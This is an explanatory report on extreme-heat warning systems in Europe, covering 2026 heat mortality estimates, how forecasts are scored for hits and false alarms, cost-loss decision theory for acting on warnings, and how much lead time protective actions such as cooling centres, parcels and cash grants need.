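# Early Warning of Extreme Heat: How Lead Time, Rarity and False Alarms Determine the Value of a Forecast

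## What an extreme-heat warning is and how forecasts are scored

An extreme-heat warning is an official notice that dangerously hot weather is likely in a named area over a stated period. In most European countries the national weather service issues it, often together with a health authority, to the public and to the hospitals, care homes, ambulance services and local councils that deal with the effects. A heat-health warning system combines a forecast, a warning threshold (the forecast temperature or probability at which a warning goes out) and a set of agreed health actions. Philadelphia set up the first such system in 1995. *Overview of Existing Heat-Health Warning Systems in Europe* (Casanueva, Burgstall and colleagues, 2019) found only one in Europe before 2001, in Lisbon. The summer of 2003 brought more than 70,000 excess deaths across 12 European countries, and by 2009, 28 countries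 had a system.

### The death toll, and how much of it is preventable

Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026), in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, estimated 50,391 heat-related deaths in 854 European cities between June and August 2026 (95% interval 46,026 to 53,878). Those cities hold almost 40% of the population of their 30 countries, so the full toll is higher. With the same populations and death rates as for earlier summers, the 2026 estimate was 45,492, compared with 29,480 for 2022 and 28,462 for 2003.

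The team modelled these deaths by applying the relation between daily mean temperature and mortality in 2000–2019 to the temperatures of 2026. Any adaptation since 2019 would make the estimate too high. The method leaves out the humidity, the hot nights and the early date of the June heatwave, which would make it too low. Official figures, which often compare registered deaths with an expected number, are broadly consistent with the estimate. France's public health agency reported 5,764 excess deaths for 17 June to 2 July alone. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA, 2026) put England's total for the summer at 5,258.

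How many of these deaths could have been prevented is much less certain. In the statement *Europe lost 200 000 people to heat in 4 years*, Kluge (2026), the European director of the World Health Organization (WHO), called most of the heat deaths of the four preceding years "entirely preventable". WHO's (2026) press note for the same day uses "many" instead of "most", and neither document gives a count of deaths averted.

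The case for "many" is still good. Heat kills largely by making the heart and kidneys work harder to cool the body, and this strain overwhelms people who are old or already ill first. About 45% of the modelled heat deaths in 2026 were among people aged 85 or older. The measures that protect them are mostly simple, such as a cooler room, enough to drink, a visit from a carer and enough staff on shift, and forecasters can usually predict the heat.

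However, heat deaths occur on the same day or within a few days, which leaves little time for anyone who starts preparing once it is hot. More than two-thirds of the 2026 deaths in the 854 cities also fell outside the worst fortnight, 17 June to 1 July. UKHSA's *What is the impact of climate change and adverse weather on summers* (2026) records deaths among older people even under yellow alerts, the lowest of England's three levels. Warnings that services reserve for the most extreme days cannot help people who die on other days.

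### From weather model to ambulance rota

A warning starts with a weather model, a computer simulation that projects the atmosphere forward in time from its observed state. Most of the 16 countries that Casanueva and colleagues reviewed use a model with a fine grid, of about 2 km, for the next few days. For heat further ahead, they use an ensemble forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The time between the issue of a forecast or warning and the start of the heat is called the lead time.

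An ensemble is a set of forecast runs that start from slightly different conditions. Forecasters need it because observations never determine the starting state exactly, and small errors grow with each simulated day. If 15 of 50 runs take a region above 32 °C on Friday, the forecast probability of exceeding 32 °C that day is 30%. A planner can trust that probability only if the forecast is reliable, meaning that the heat arrives on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. As lead time grows, the runs diverge and probabilities near 0% or 100% become rarer. The 16 countries issue their warnings two to eight days ahead.

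England's alert of May 2026 is a useful example. The Met Office, the national weather service, monitors its regional forecasts of daytime and night-time temperature. When these reach set thresholds, it and UKHSA assess the heat's possible effects and how likely they are, according to the Met Office's *Heat-health Alert service*. The severity and likelihood of the effects together determine whether the alert is yellow, amber or red. A yellow alert can therefore mean that mild effects are almost certain or that there is a small chance of severe ones.

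In a briefing note dated 20 May, UKHSA (2026) announced a yellow alert for five regions from 9 a.m. on 22 May to 5 p.m. on 27 May. The alert season starts on 1 June, but the agency acted early because the forecast had met its impact thresholds. Another UKHSA notice for the same heat put an amber alert in place until 5 p.m. on 27 May, and a yellow alert for the four regions the briefing note did not cover. Amber means that the agency expects vulnerable people to use health services more and people over 65 or with heart or lung disease to face a higher risk.

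Alerts then go to everyone on the agency's register, with "as much lead time to the event as is possible", according to UKHSA's *Heat-Health Alert action card for national government*. Recipients work out what the alert means locally and respond by phoning people who live alone, adding ambulance crews or changing shifts in care homes.

A month later the same services faced a much worse heatwave. On Monday 22 June the Met Office issued a red warning for the Wednesday and Thursday, with at least 39 °C forecast, according to Xinhua's *Britain issues rare red heat warning amid record-breaking heatwave* (2026). The old June record was 35.6 °C. Every ambulance service in England had some of its busiest days ever during the heatwave, according to data obtained by the website Carbon Brief and reported in *Revealed* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Two days' notice did not prevent the surge in demand and could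 at most give managers time to find crews.

In June 2026 WHO's European office published the second edition of *Heat–Health Action Plans*, its guidance on the planning needed to support a warning. The new edition, which updates the 2008 text, divides a plan into eight core elements.

| Core element | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Governance | A lead body, clear roles, coordination between sectors |
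| Heat-health warning system | Forecast indicators, thresholds, graded levels, linked actions |
| Populations at increased risk | Who and where they are, and how help reaches them |
| Communication | Messages that people can act on, through channels they use |
| Health system resilience | Staffing, supplies and continuity of care during heat |
| Reducing heat exposure | Cooler homes, buildings and streets |
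| Heat-health surveillance | Timely data on illness and deaths |
| Monitoring, evaluation and learning | Review after each season, and changes to thresholds |

The warning system is one of eight elements in the WHO guidance. WHO states that warnings reduce harm only if they trigger measures the parties have agreed beforehand. For each warning level, it recommends a written table of minimum actions, with the responsible body, the deadline and the conditions for starting and stopping. It also recommends naming an institution to receive and pass on warnings at night and at weekends. It suggests giving advance notice several days ahead and issuing the warning itself 24 to 48 hours before the heat.

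### What counts as extreme

Warning services define extreme heat in several ways. Some use a fixed temperature. Switzerland's Level 3 warning, for example, requires a daily mean of at least 25 °C on three or more consecutive days. Others compare the temperature with past temperatures at the same place and count, for example, the hottest 5% of summer days there (those above the 95th percentile) as extreme. Others use expected deaths. Italy's system estimates how mortality rises in each city with apparent temperature, a measure of how hot the air feels, and bases its warning levels on the expected deaths.

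The choice of threshold sets the base rate, the share of days on which the event happens. A percentile fixes the base rate in advance. The hottest 5% of days make up four or five of the 92 days from June to August, in both Athens and Helsinki, as long as the climate stays similar to that of the years used to set the percentile. With a fixed temperature, the base rate depends on the local climate. National thresholds for the daily maximum range from 30 °C in Belarus to 38 °C in Greece, and the Belarusian threshold would keep Greece under warning for much of the summer. With a threshold based on expected deaths, the base rate depends on the population as well as the weather, since an older population reaches the same risk at a lower temperature.

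Base rates also change as the climate warms. Casanueva and colleagues caution that services that keep today's thresholds will warn more often and may lose credibility. Some events are so rare that there are few cases to score. For example, UKHSA has issued red heat-health alerts in only two summers, 2022 and 2026.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Scoring a warning service means comparing its warnings with what happened. In a hypothetical but plausible summer of 122 days, from 1 June to 30 September, extreme heat came on 10 days, and the service had issued warnings for 12.

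| | Heat came | Heat did not come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 (hits) | 4 (false alarms) | 12 |
| No warning | 2 (misses) | 108 (correct negatives) | 110 |
| Total | 10 | 112 | 122 |

Four numbers come out of this table:

- Base rate: 10 of 122 days, or 8%.
- Hit rate, the share of events that the service had warned of: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- False-alarm rate, the share of days without the event on which it warned anyway: 4 of 112, or 3.6%.
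- False-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed: 4 of 12, or 33%.

The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio are easy to confuse, and some papers call the ratio the "false alarm rate". Both count the same four false alarms, but the rate divides them by the many days without extreme heat, while the ratio divides them by the few warnings issued. A hospital manager notices the ratio, because one warning in three was not followed by extreme heat.

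The Australian weather research centre CAWCR, in its guide to checking forecasts, uses a made-up year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives. The false-alarm ratio is 32%, almost the same as for the heat warnings above, but the false-alarm rate is 15%, four times as high. It rained on 105 days that year, so there were many hits to balance the false alarms. Extreme heat is rare and allows few hits, so even a very low false-alarm rate makes a large share of the warnings false. WHO asks countries to evaluate their systems by sensitivity, which is the hit rate, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. The invented heat-warning service has a specificity of 96%, but a third of its warnings are false.

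The counts in the table also depend on how the evaluator matches warnings to days and defines an extreme day. If a warning is for Wednesday and the heat arrives on Thursday, a day-by-day count records one false alarm and one miss, though a carer who made visits on both days lost very little. If a day counts as extreme only when deaths rise, a warning that prompted good care and so kept deaths down goes into the table as a false alarm. In many places nobody could fill in a table based on deaths, because only around half the countries in WHO's European Region routinely monitor illness and deaths from heat.

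### Skill and value

The simplest score, the share of days the service got right, is close to useless for rare events. The invented service was right on 116 of 122 days, or 95%, but a service that never warned would have been right on 112, or 92%. Skill instead measures how much better a forecast is than a simple reference, such as the long-run average. Here the natural reference is to forecast "no extreme heat today" every day, which is wrong on 10 days in the summer. The service was wrong on 6 days, 40% fewer, so its skill is 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference.

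A forecast's value is how much better off a decision-maker is for having it, which is different from its skill. A forecast that identifies all ten hot days with no false alarms has a perfect skill score of 1, but if it comes out at noon on the day itself, it has no value to a manager who needs a day to arrange extra shifts.

CAWCR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. However, the forecast is accurate rather than skilful, because the long-run average would predict the same thing.

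A forecast with low skill can also be valuable. Suppose another service warns on 30 days, catching all 10 hot days and raising 20 false alarms. It is wrong twice as often as the reference, so its skill is −1. Suppose also that protective action costs 1 unit a day, and that a hot day without protection costs 20 units, all of which action would prevent. The summer then costs 200 units with no warnings, 52 with the service that issues 12 warnings (12 for action and 40 for the two misses), and 30 with the service that issues 30. A planner should therefore prefer the service with 30 warnings, even though it has the lowest skill of the three.

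CAWCR makes the same point about fog at airports, where deliberate over-warning can be justified if a miss is expensive. This holds only while a miss is expensive. If an unprotected hot day cost 2 units instead of 20, the summer would cost 20 units with no warnings, 16 with the 12-warning service and 30 with the 30-warning service, which is worse than having no forecast. The cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss that action prevents, would rise from 0.05 to 0.5 even though the weather and the forecasts had not changed.

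## Decision theory: how rarity and false alarms set the value of a warning

### When a probability is high enough to act on

The cost-loss ratio determines how high a forecast probability must be to justify acting. Suppose a care-home manager can spend C on extra staff and cooled rooms for one day, and that this would prevent the whole of a loss L if extreme heat came. On a day when the forecast probability of heat is p, acting costs C whether or not the heat comes. Not acting costs L if the heat comes and nothing otherwise, which averages p × L over many such days. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L exceeds C, or p exceeds C/L.

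This is the cost-loss rule, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model behind it to a 1922 paper by the meteorologist Anders Ångström. With the costs used earlier, 1 unit for a day of protection and 20 for an unprotected hot day, the manager should act whenever the probability of a hot day is above 5%.

Anyone who follows the rule will very often act unnecessarily. If the forecast probability is 6% on each of 100 days, heat will come on about six of them. Acting on all 100 days costs 100 units and ignoring all 100 forecasts costs about 120, so acting is the right choice even though about 94 of the 100 actions are unnecessary.

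The rule works only if the forecast is reliable. If heat follows a "6%" forecast on only 3% of occasions, the manager spends 100 units to avoid an average loss of 60. Forecasters can correct this by using past records to relabel the 6% as 3%. In *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2020) compared the European Centre's 50-run ensemble forecasts of two indices that combine temperature and humidity with observations from 1,459 European weather stations in the summer of 2017. For users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios, the raw forecasts were worse than knowing only the base rate. A simple adjustment for the difference between an 18 km grid square and a single station made them useful to almost all users.

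### Relative economic value

The cost-loss rule covers one day. To value a warning service over many summers, we compare a user's average daily expense when following the warnings with what it would be if the user knew only the base rate, and if the user had a perfect forecast. Dividing every expense by L leaves the cost-loss ratio, r, as the only difference between users. The base rate is o, the hit rate is H and the false-alarm rate is F.

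- A user who follows the warnings pays r on every day with a warning, which is a share Ho + F(1 − o) of all days, and loses 1 on every missed event, a share o(1 − H). The expense is r(Ho + F(1 − o)) + o(1 − H).
- A user who knows only the base rate has two sensible policies. Acting every day costs r, and never acting costs o. The expense is the smaller of the two, min(r, o).
- A user with a perfect forecast acts only on the days when the event happens, at an expense of ro.

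Relative economic value, V, is the saving from the warnings as a share of the saving from a perfect forecast:

V = (min(r, o) − r(Ho + F(1 − o)) − o(1 − H)) / (min(r, o) − ro)

A forecast's relative value is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is no better than the base rate, and negative if following the warnings costs more than ignoring them. Forecasters use the same expression for other hazards, such as road icing in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026).

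In the invented summer of 122 days, with a ratio of 0.05, never acting would have cost 200 units and acting every day 122, so the baseline is 122. A perfect forecast would have cost 10. The service with 12 warnings cost 52, which gives it a V of 70/112, or 0.63. The service with 30 warnings cost 30 and scores 0.82. When the loss falls to 2 units and the ratio rises to 0.5, the baseline becomes never acting, at 20 units, and the two services score 0.4 and −1. The baseline matters for heat planning because some protection, such as shading or a standing visiting rota, can run all summer. If a measure is cheap enough, running it all summer is the best policy without a forecast.

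V is highest for the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. For that user, acting every day and never acting cost the same, so the base rate doesn't help choose between them and a forecast can add the most. Setting r = o makes the numerator o(1 − o)(H − F) and the denominator o(1 − o), so the peak value is H − F.

For users on either side of the peak, the formula simplifies to:

- r above o: V = H − F × (1 − o)/o × r/(1 − r)
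- r below o: V = 1 − F − (1 − H) × o/(1 − o) × (1 − r)/r

The saving shrinks as r rises above o, because each false alarm costs more, and as r falls below o, because acting every day would have avoided the misses cheaply.

### Which users a yes/no warning helps

A service that issues only "warning" or "no warning" gives its users two probabilities to work with. One is the chance of heat after a warning, which equals one minus the false-alarm ratio. The other is the chance of heat after "no warning", which is the share of quiet days on which the event happened anyway. By the cost-loss rule, a user should act on a warning only if r is below the chance of heat after a warning, and should stand down only if r is above the chance of heat after "no warning". Users outside that range would do the same thing every day whatever the service announced, so its announcements are of no use to them. Setting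 V to zero in the two formulas above gives the same limits:

- upper limit: Ho / (Ho + F(1 − o))
- lower limit: o(1 − H) / (o(1 − H) + (1 − o)(1 − F))

The upper limit depends only on the number of hits per false alarm. Weigel (2006) points out that a broad class of users can tell from this ratio alone whether a forecast could save them money.

Even a decent forecast can be useful only to users within a narrow range of cost-loss ratios. In Richardson's example, a single five-day forecast of more than 1 mm of rain gave users with ratios near 0.3 about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6.

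An ensemble helps a wider range of users because it gives a probability, and each user can choose how high that probability must be before acting. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, measured the difference by converting a single-forecast AI weather model into an ensemble. For temperatures in each weather station's top 10%, forecast one day ahead, the single forecast helped users with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56. The ensemble helped those between 0.01 and 0.71, and its peak value was around 0.7, compared with 0.47 for the single forecast.

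Users get this benefit only if they choose the right threshold. In *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, a newsletter article on the European Centre's ensemble, Richardson considered a user with a ratio of 0.1 and six-day forecasts of temperatures well above normal. Acting at a forecast probability of 10% or more gave this user 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Waiting until the probability passed 50% gave no value.

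Published value curves usually show the best result that any threshold could have achieved on past data. Real users do worse for several reasons. According to CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a threshold that suited past conditions may not suit later ones, and a small sample may have picked out the wrong threshold. Small samples are a serious problem for heat, because a record of 20 summers may hold only a few dozen extreme days. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009) models users who learn how good a forecast is by trial and reward, and finds that they realise less than the standard value. The shortfall is greatest for users with intermediate cost/loss ratios and for forecasts of intermediate skill.

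### The same service with a rarer event

Suppose a warning service has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It covers 100 towns for 100 summer days each, or 10,000 town-days. Extreme heat occurs on 5% of days in one climate and 0.5% in another.

| | Heat on 5% of days | Heat on 0.5% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Hot days | 500 | 50 |
| Hits | 400 | 40 |
| Misses | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 475 | 498 |
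| False-alarm ratio | 54% | 93% |
| Ratios of users who gain | 1.1% to 46% | 0.1% to 7.4% |
| Peak V | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ratio at which V peaks | 5% | 0.5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, while the number of hits falls to a tenth. The public therefore sees about half of the warnings come true in one climate and only one in 14 in the other, although the forecasters are equally good at telling hot days from ordinary ones.

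A warning multiplies the odds of heat by H/F, which is 16 here. If heat comes on 5% of days, the odds are 1 to 19 before the warning and 16 to 19 after it, a probability of 46%. If heat comes on 0.5% of days, the odds are 1 to 199 before and 16 to 199 after, a probability of 7.4%. The warning is equally strong evidence in both climates, but heat is much less likely to begin with in the second.

When heat is rarer, the range of users who gain from warnings shifts towards lower cost-loss ratios, so the effect of rarity depends on the ratios real users have. Richardson collected estimates from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI ensemble model of that name, concentrates on ratios between about 0.01 and 0.2 for severe weather, as more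 typical in practice. If those ratios carried over to the example, nearly all of these users would gain in the climate with heat on 5% of days, except those with ratios below 0.011, who should protect every day. With heat on 0.5% of days, the road gritters and some of the airlines would do better to ignore the warnings. Estimates for heat alerts themselves belong with the threshold and cost studies.

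Three managers with ratios of 2%, 5% and 10% get very different results from the same service. The table below shows each manager's net saving over 10,000 days compared with the best policy without a forecast, in units of the loss from one unprotected hot day.

| Manager's ratio | V, heat on 5% of days | Saving | V, heat on 0.5% of days | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.43 | 83 | 0.60 | 29 |
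| 5% | 0.75 | 356 | 0.28 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 313 | −0.31 | −14 |

The manager with a ratio of 2% gets a higher V when heat is rarer. With heat on 5% of days, this manager's best policy without a forecast is to act every day, and the service's misses alone cost about half of what a perfect forecast would save. With heat on 0.5% of days, the best policy without a forecast is never to act, and misses and false alarms together cost only about 40%. The absolute saving still falls, from 83 to 29, because V is a share of what a perfect forecast would save, and that amount is much smaller with 50 hot days than with 500. A planner who compares two services by V alone can therefore prefer one that prevents far less harm.

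The absolute saving also depends on how bad the rare event is. Suppose the rarer heat does ten times as much damage per day and protection costs the same. The cost-loss ratio of the manager who had 5% then falls to 0.5%, exactly at the peak of the value curve. The service saves 37 of the larger losses, equal to 373 of the smaller ones, slightly more than the 356 it saved when heat was common. This is the basic argument for warning of very rare and very dangerous heat despite a false-alarm ratio above 90%. It depends on damage per day rising roughly in proportion to the event's rarity.

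A forecast can have a low general skill score and still be valuable to some users. Richardson evaluated five-day ensemble forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened on about 2% of occasions. Peak V was about 0.6, but the Brier skill score, a common measure of how good probability forecasts are, was only 0.06. The Brier skill score was much lower because it equals the average V over users spread evenly across all ratios from 0 to 1, and with such a rare event, only the few users with low ratios gain much.

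The example holds H and F fixed, which favours the rarer event. In Richardson's newsletter figures, for temperature forecasts over Europe in early 1998, H − F was lower for larger departures from normal. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of magnetic disturbances caused by the solar wind. As the threshold for a disturbance rose, the value of the basic model fell and fewer users gained. With turbulence data added, raising the threshold barely changed the ratio at which the value reached zero, so some of the loss came from the forecast model, not just from rarity. How quickly H falls for very hot days has to be measured from forecast archives.

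If hot days in this example were ten times rarer, the service would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5% to keep catching 80% of them and hold its false-alarm ratio at 54%.

### When false alarms lower compliance

All of this assumes that people act when warned. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) asked what happens if false alarms make people less willing to act. In their version of the fable, answering a call costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf might take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. The boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his calls could then be false. The villagers stopped responding when about 67% of his calls were false.

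Their model adds a compliance rate q, the probability that a person acts when warned. On a day with a warning, the expected cost is qC + (1 − q)pL. If q does not depend on what the service does, the best warning threshold is still C/L. Low compliance then reduces the benefit of every warning by the same proportion and is no reason to issue fewer.

The threshold should change only if q depends on it. Roulston and Smith assume that compliance rises with the warning threshold, which they write p_w, according to the formula

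q = p_w^λ

The exponent λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. At λ = 0 everyone complies. At λ = 1 a threshold of 30% brings 30% compliance, and at higher values people respond only to near-certain warnings. A lower threshold means a higher false-alarm ratio (which the two authors call the "false alarm rate"), so the threshold represents people's experience of false alarms.

In the simplest case, every forecast probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, λ is 1, and protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss. Warnings above the threshold p_w then cover a share 1 − p_w² of all events, and a share p_w of people act on them, so the service prevents a share p_w(1 − p_w²) of the total loss. With a threshold of 1%, nearly every event has a warning, but only 1% of people respond, so the service prevents 1% of the loss. With a threshold of 90%, 90% of people respond,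 but the warnings cover only 19% of events, so it prevents 17%. The service prevents the most loss, 38%, at a threshold of 1/√3, or about 58%, where the derivative 1 − 3p_w² is zero.

Roulston and Smith note that 58% is close to the 60% threshold that the Met Office then used for its early warnings of severe weather. Under the ordinary cost-loss rule, a 60% threshold would suit only people for whom protection costs 60% of the loss, a ratio far too high for most severe weather. Imperfect compliance may be one reason the threshold was so high.

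The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which the two authors vary. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and people who are only mildly intolerant of false alarms (λ about 0.2), the best threshold is about 30%. The formula gives 40% compliance at a threshold of 1% and 79% at 30%, and raising the threshold from 1% to 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half. This is the largest saving they find, and it is relative to a service that warns at 1%, not to having no forecast. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the largest saving is about 30%, and with 0.5, adjusting the threshold saves little.

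Extreme heat is rare, and for rare events most forecast probabilities are low. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that the frequency of forecasts falls exponentially as the forecast probability rises. Early severe-weather forecasts from the European Centre's ensemble show a similar pattern. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best warning threshold saves less than 5%.

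Their formulas show why. For an event that happens on 10% of days, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 and λ = 1, the forecast probability reaches 60% on only about one day in 400, so a service that waited for 60% would warn of fewer than 2% of the events. The best threshold is 20%, which cuts the expected cost by only about 2% compared with warning at 10%. Even at the best threshold, the forecasts are worth about 15% of what they would be worth if everyone complied. A threshold of 60% becomes the best choice only if λ is about 5, and when people are that intolerant of false alarms, warnings bring almost no benefit.

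Raising the warning threshold therefore does little for a service that worries about false alarms eroding trust if its forecasts are seldom confident. Sharper forecasts would help much more. An ideal system would mostly issue probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a high threshold would miss few events and cause few false alarms.

The weakest part of the model is the compliance formula. Roulston and Smith chose it for its shape and say that the real relationship is poorly understood. They point out that people may copy their neighbours, as in an evacuation, or react mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. Experiments and surveys have to test whether people do stop responding. Ignoring warnings can also be the right choice. In the climate where heat comes on 0.5% of days, a person with a ratio of 10% is better off ignoring them, and a campaign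 that persuaded this person to comply would do harm.

Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should issue probabilities and leave the decision to users, because any yes/no warning contains a guess about users' costs and their tolerance for false alarms. This is good advice for a hospital trust with an analyst, but much less practical for a care assistant or a person living alone, who needs to know whether to do something today. A heat-health warning system also needs one agreed trigger so that different services act together. The warning service therefore still has to make that guess, but it can at least state it openly.

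### What the model leaves out

**Partial protection.** Extra staff and cool rooms prevent only some heat deaths. Richardson shows that the same formulas hold if L means only the part of the loss that action prevents. Suppose protection costs 1 unit and an unprotected hot day costs 20, but protection prevents only 8 of the 20. The ratio of cost to preventable loss is then 1/8, or 12.5%, instead of 5%. In the worked example, a manager with this ratio still gains by following the warnings when heat comes on 5% of days, but loses when it comes on 0.5%. Overestimating how well a measure works can therefore make a useless warning look worthwhile.

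The cost-loss rule minimises average expense over many days, but a risk-averse manager may reasonably fear one disastrous day more than a long series of small costs. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is to the person deciding. The manager judges what chance of the full loss would be as bad as paying for protection with certainty. If the answer is 2%, the manager should act at 2%, even if the ratio of cost to loss is 5%. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse. Some are so risk-averse that warnings don't affect their decisions. With heat on 5% of days, a manager who wants to act at 1% should protect residents every day, because the chance of heat after "no warning" is 1.1%. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) uses a more general model for farmers, in which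 risk aversion, actions and payoffs can take any form. For farmers who take the stated probabilities at face value, the forecasts also need to be reliable.

A public warning uses one threshold for people with many different cost-loss ratios. In the climate with heat on 0.5% of days, suppose that half the users have a ratio of 2% and half have 15%, and that an unprotected hot day costs each of them the same. If everyone follows the warnings for 10,000 days, each user with the low ratio ends up 29 losses better off than by never acting, and each user with the high ratio ends up 41 losses worse off, so the group loses overall. If the users with the high ratio ignore the warnings, the group gains. *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts* (Wilks, 2001) therefore plots value over the full range of ratios instead of giving a single figure. Graded alerts partly solve the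 problem, since a yellow alert can prompt cheap measures and a red one expensive measures.

**Harm that comes in degrees.** The model assumes one event and one loss, but heat does more damage at 38 °C than at 33 °C. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) looked for weather decisions whose costs had already been fully specified, found none, and made up their own. In one, about protecting the public from heat, the loss rises gradually to a maximum at a chosen temperature between 30 °C and 38 °C. They compared the European Centre's ensemble with an AI model and found that the better model varied from one decision to another, even between similar ones. A warning service that picks its forecast model by a general accuracy score may therefore not get the one that suits its own decisions.

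Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, accept that a loss can include human suffering, but the calculation still needs a number for it. The cost-loss rule also assumes that the cost of protection (C) and the loss without it (L) fall on the same person. With heat, a council or care company usually pays for protection, while a frail resident bears most of the loss. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low and act too late. A false alarm can also be unfair, for example if an outdoor worker loses a day's pay because of a warning meant mainly for people over 85. A planner can give extra weight to the people at greatest risk, which raises L and lowers the threshold for acting, but how much weight to give is an ethical choice that better forecasts do not settle.

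The model treats each day separately, with a single decision to act or not. In a real heatwave, staff tire and budgets run down, so the cost of acting may be higher on the fifth day than on the first. A manager who is unsure today can also often wait for tomorrow's forecast, but will then have less time to prepare.

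## Decision theory: how far ahead to act

A heatwave warning is not necessarily more valuable when it comes earlier. Five days ahead, a council still has time to list isolated residents, hire staff and open cooling centres, but the heat may never come. By the evening before, the forecast is close to certain, but the council may only have time to send a text message.

Suppose extreme heat occurs on 5% of days, protection costs 10 each time a planner acts, and an unprotected hot day costs 100. Staff can prevent only 60 of the 100 with one day's notice, but all of it with three days or more. The table covers 1,000 days and uses invented hit rates and false-alarm rates that, like real ones, worsen with lead time.

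| Lead time | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Loss prevented | Spent on protection | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 2% | 2,700 | 640 | 2,060 |
| 3 days | 80% | 4% | 4,000 | 780 | 3,220 |
| 7 days | 50% | 8% | 2,500 | 1,010 | 1,490 |

Three days' notice is best here because the measure already works fully with that much notice, and a longer lead only adds misses and false alarms. A measure that needed at least a week's notice to work would have to rely on the seven-day forecast, and would still save 1,490. The best lead time therefore depends on how long the action takes.

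### How long protective actions take

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) funds heat plans with unusually specific timelines. Its *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2023) for Bangladesh allows one or two days to set up a cooling station in Dhaka. Cash grants take longer. After half a day of training, volunteers start collecting household data five to seven days before the heat, then shorten the list of households about three days before it.

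In Kyrgyzstan the national weather service gives four days' notice. According to the IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2023) for the country, planners excluded cash because distributing it might take longer than that. They chose food parcels, hygiene kits and air conditioners for care homes and orphanages instead. Suppliers deliver these under contracts signed in advance.

IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025) describes how the Kyrgyz Red Crescent used the plan in July 2025. The forecast of heat for 20 to 24 July arrived on 15 July, the society alerted its suppliers on 16 July, and 2,500 households collected their parcels on 18 and 19 July, the last two days before the forecast heat. Heat restrictions on heavy vehicles forced staff to rebook smaller ones at short notice, and many experienced staff were busy with other summer operations. Heat can thus slow preparations,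 which is a reason not to leave deliveries to the last day.

The Red Cross EU Office's *How the Nepal Red Cross Society and Communities in Nepalgunj...* describes the sequence of actions in the Nepalese city, counted from the day of the forecast: broadcasts and text messages by day 2, visits to elderly and ill residents on days 1 to 3, cooling centres and water tankers on day 4, and hospital preparations on day 5. This is a publicity account rather than a log, but the order is informative.

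Stockpiles take the longest to prepare. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Red Cross in West Africa bought relief supplies early in 2008 because a seasonal forecast pointed to heavy rain. When floods came, supplies were available in about 2 days instead of about 40.

| Action | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages by radio, text and loudspeaker | 1 to 2 days | Nepalgunj |
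| Visits to isolated or ill people | Up to 3 days | Nepalgunj |
| Cooling stations | 1 to 2 days | Dhaka |
| Parcels from suppliers already under contract | 3 to 4 days | Kyrgyzstan |
| Cash grants, including household lists | 5 to 7 days | Dhaka |
| New relief stock | About 40 days | West Africa (floods) |

The lead time needed to change staffing and working hours varies. An employer can move a shift at short notice, but a rickshaw driver who stops at midday loses income. People in Dhaka told the Red Crescent that with earlier warning they would save some of their daily earnings for the hot days, which takes several days. Hospitals that need extra staff may have to call people back from holiday. *Understanding the global landscape of heat early warning systems* (Pereira Marghidan, Budimir and colleagues, 2026) reports that many French doctors, social workers and relatives were on holiday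 during the 2003 heatwave.

Their review puts the usual lead time of heat warnings at two to five days, longer than the zero to three days given in an earlier review, *Occupational heat stress assessment and protective strategies*. Two to five days is enough time for messages, visits and cooling stations, barely enough for parcels, and usually too little for cash, new stock or a changed holiday rota.

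Pereira Marghidan and colleagues note that warning services often choose to wait until the forecast is nearly certain before warning the public, and that some face legal limits on how early they may warn. For staffing and stockpiles, the review recommends seasonal forecasts and sub-seasonal ones, which look roughly two weeks to a month ahead. Both give only the chance of a warmer-than-normal period, without a date.

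Domeisen, Büeler and colleagues (2025), in *Preparing for extreme heat events in a changing climate*, argue that countries, towns and institutions often need more time to prepare than current warnings give them, and that this may be why many have no heat plan. They give no preparation times, so the argument rests on their experience; several of them work at or with the Swiss weather service. They also argue that warnings several weeks ahead are possible in principle, which researchers can test using forecast archives.

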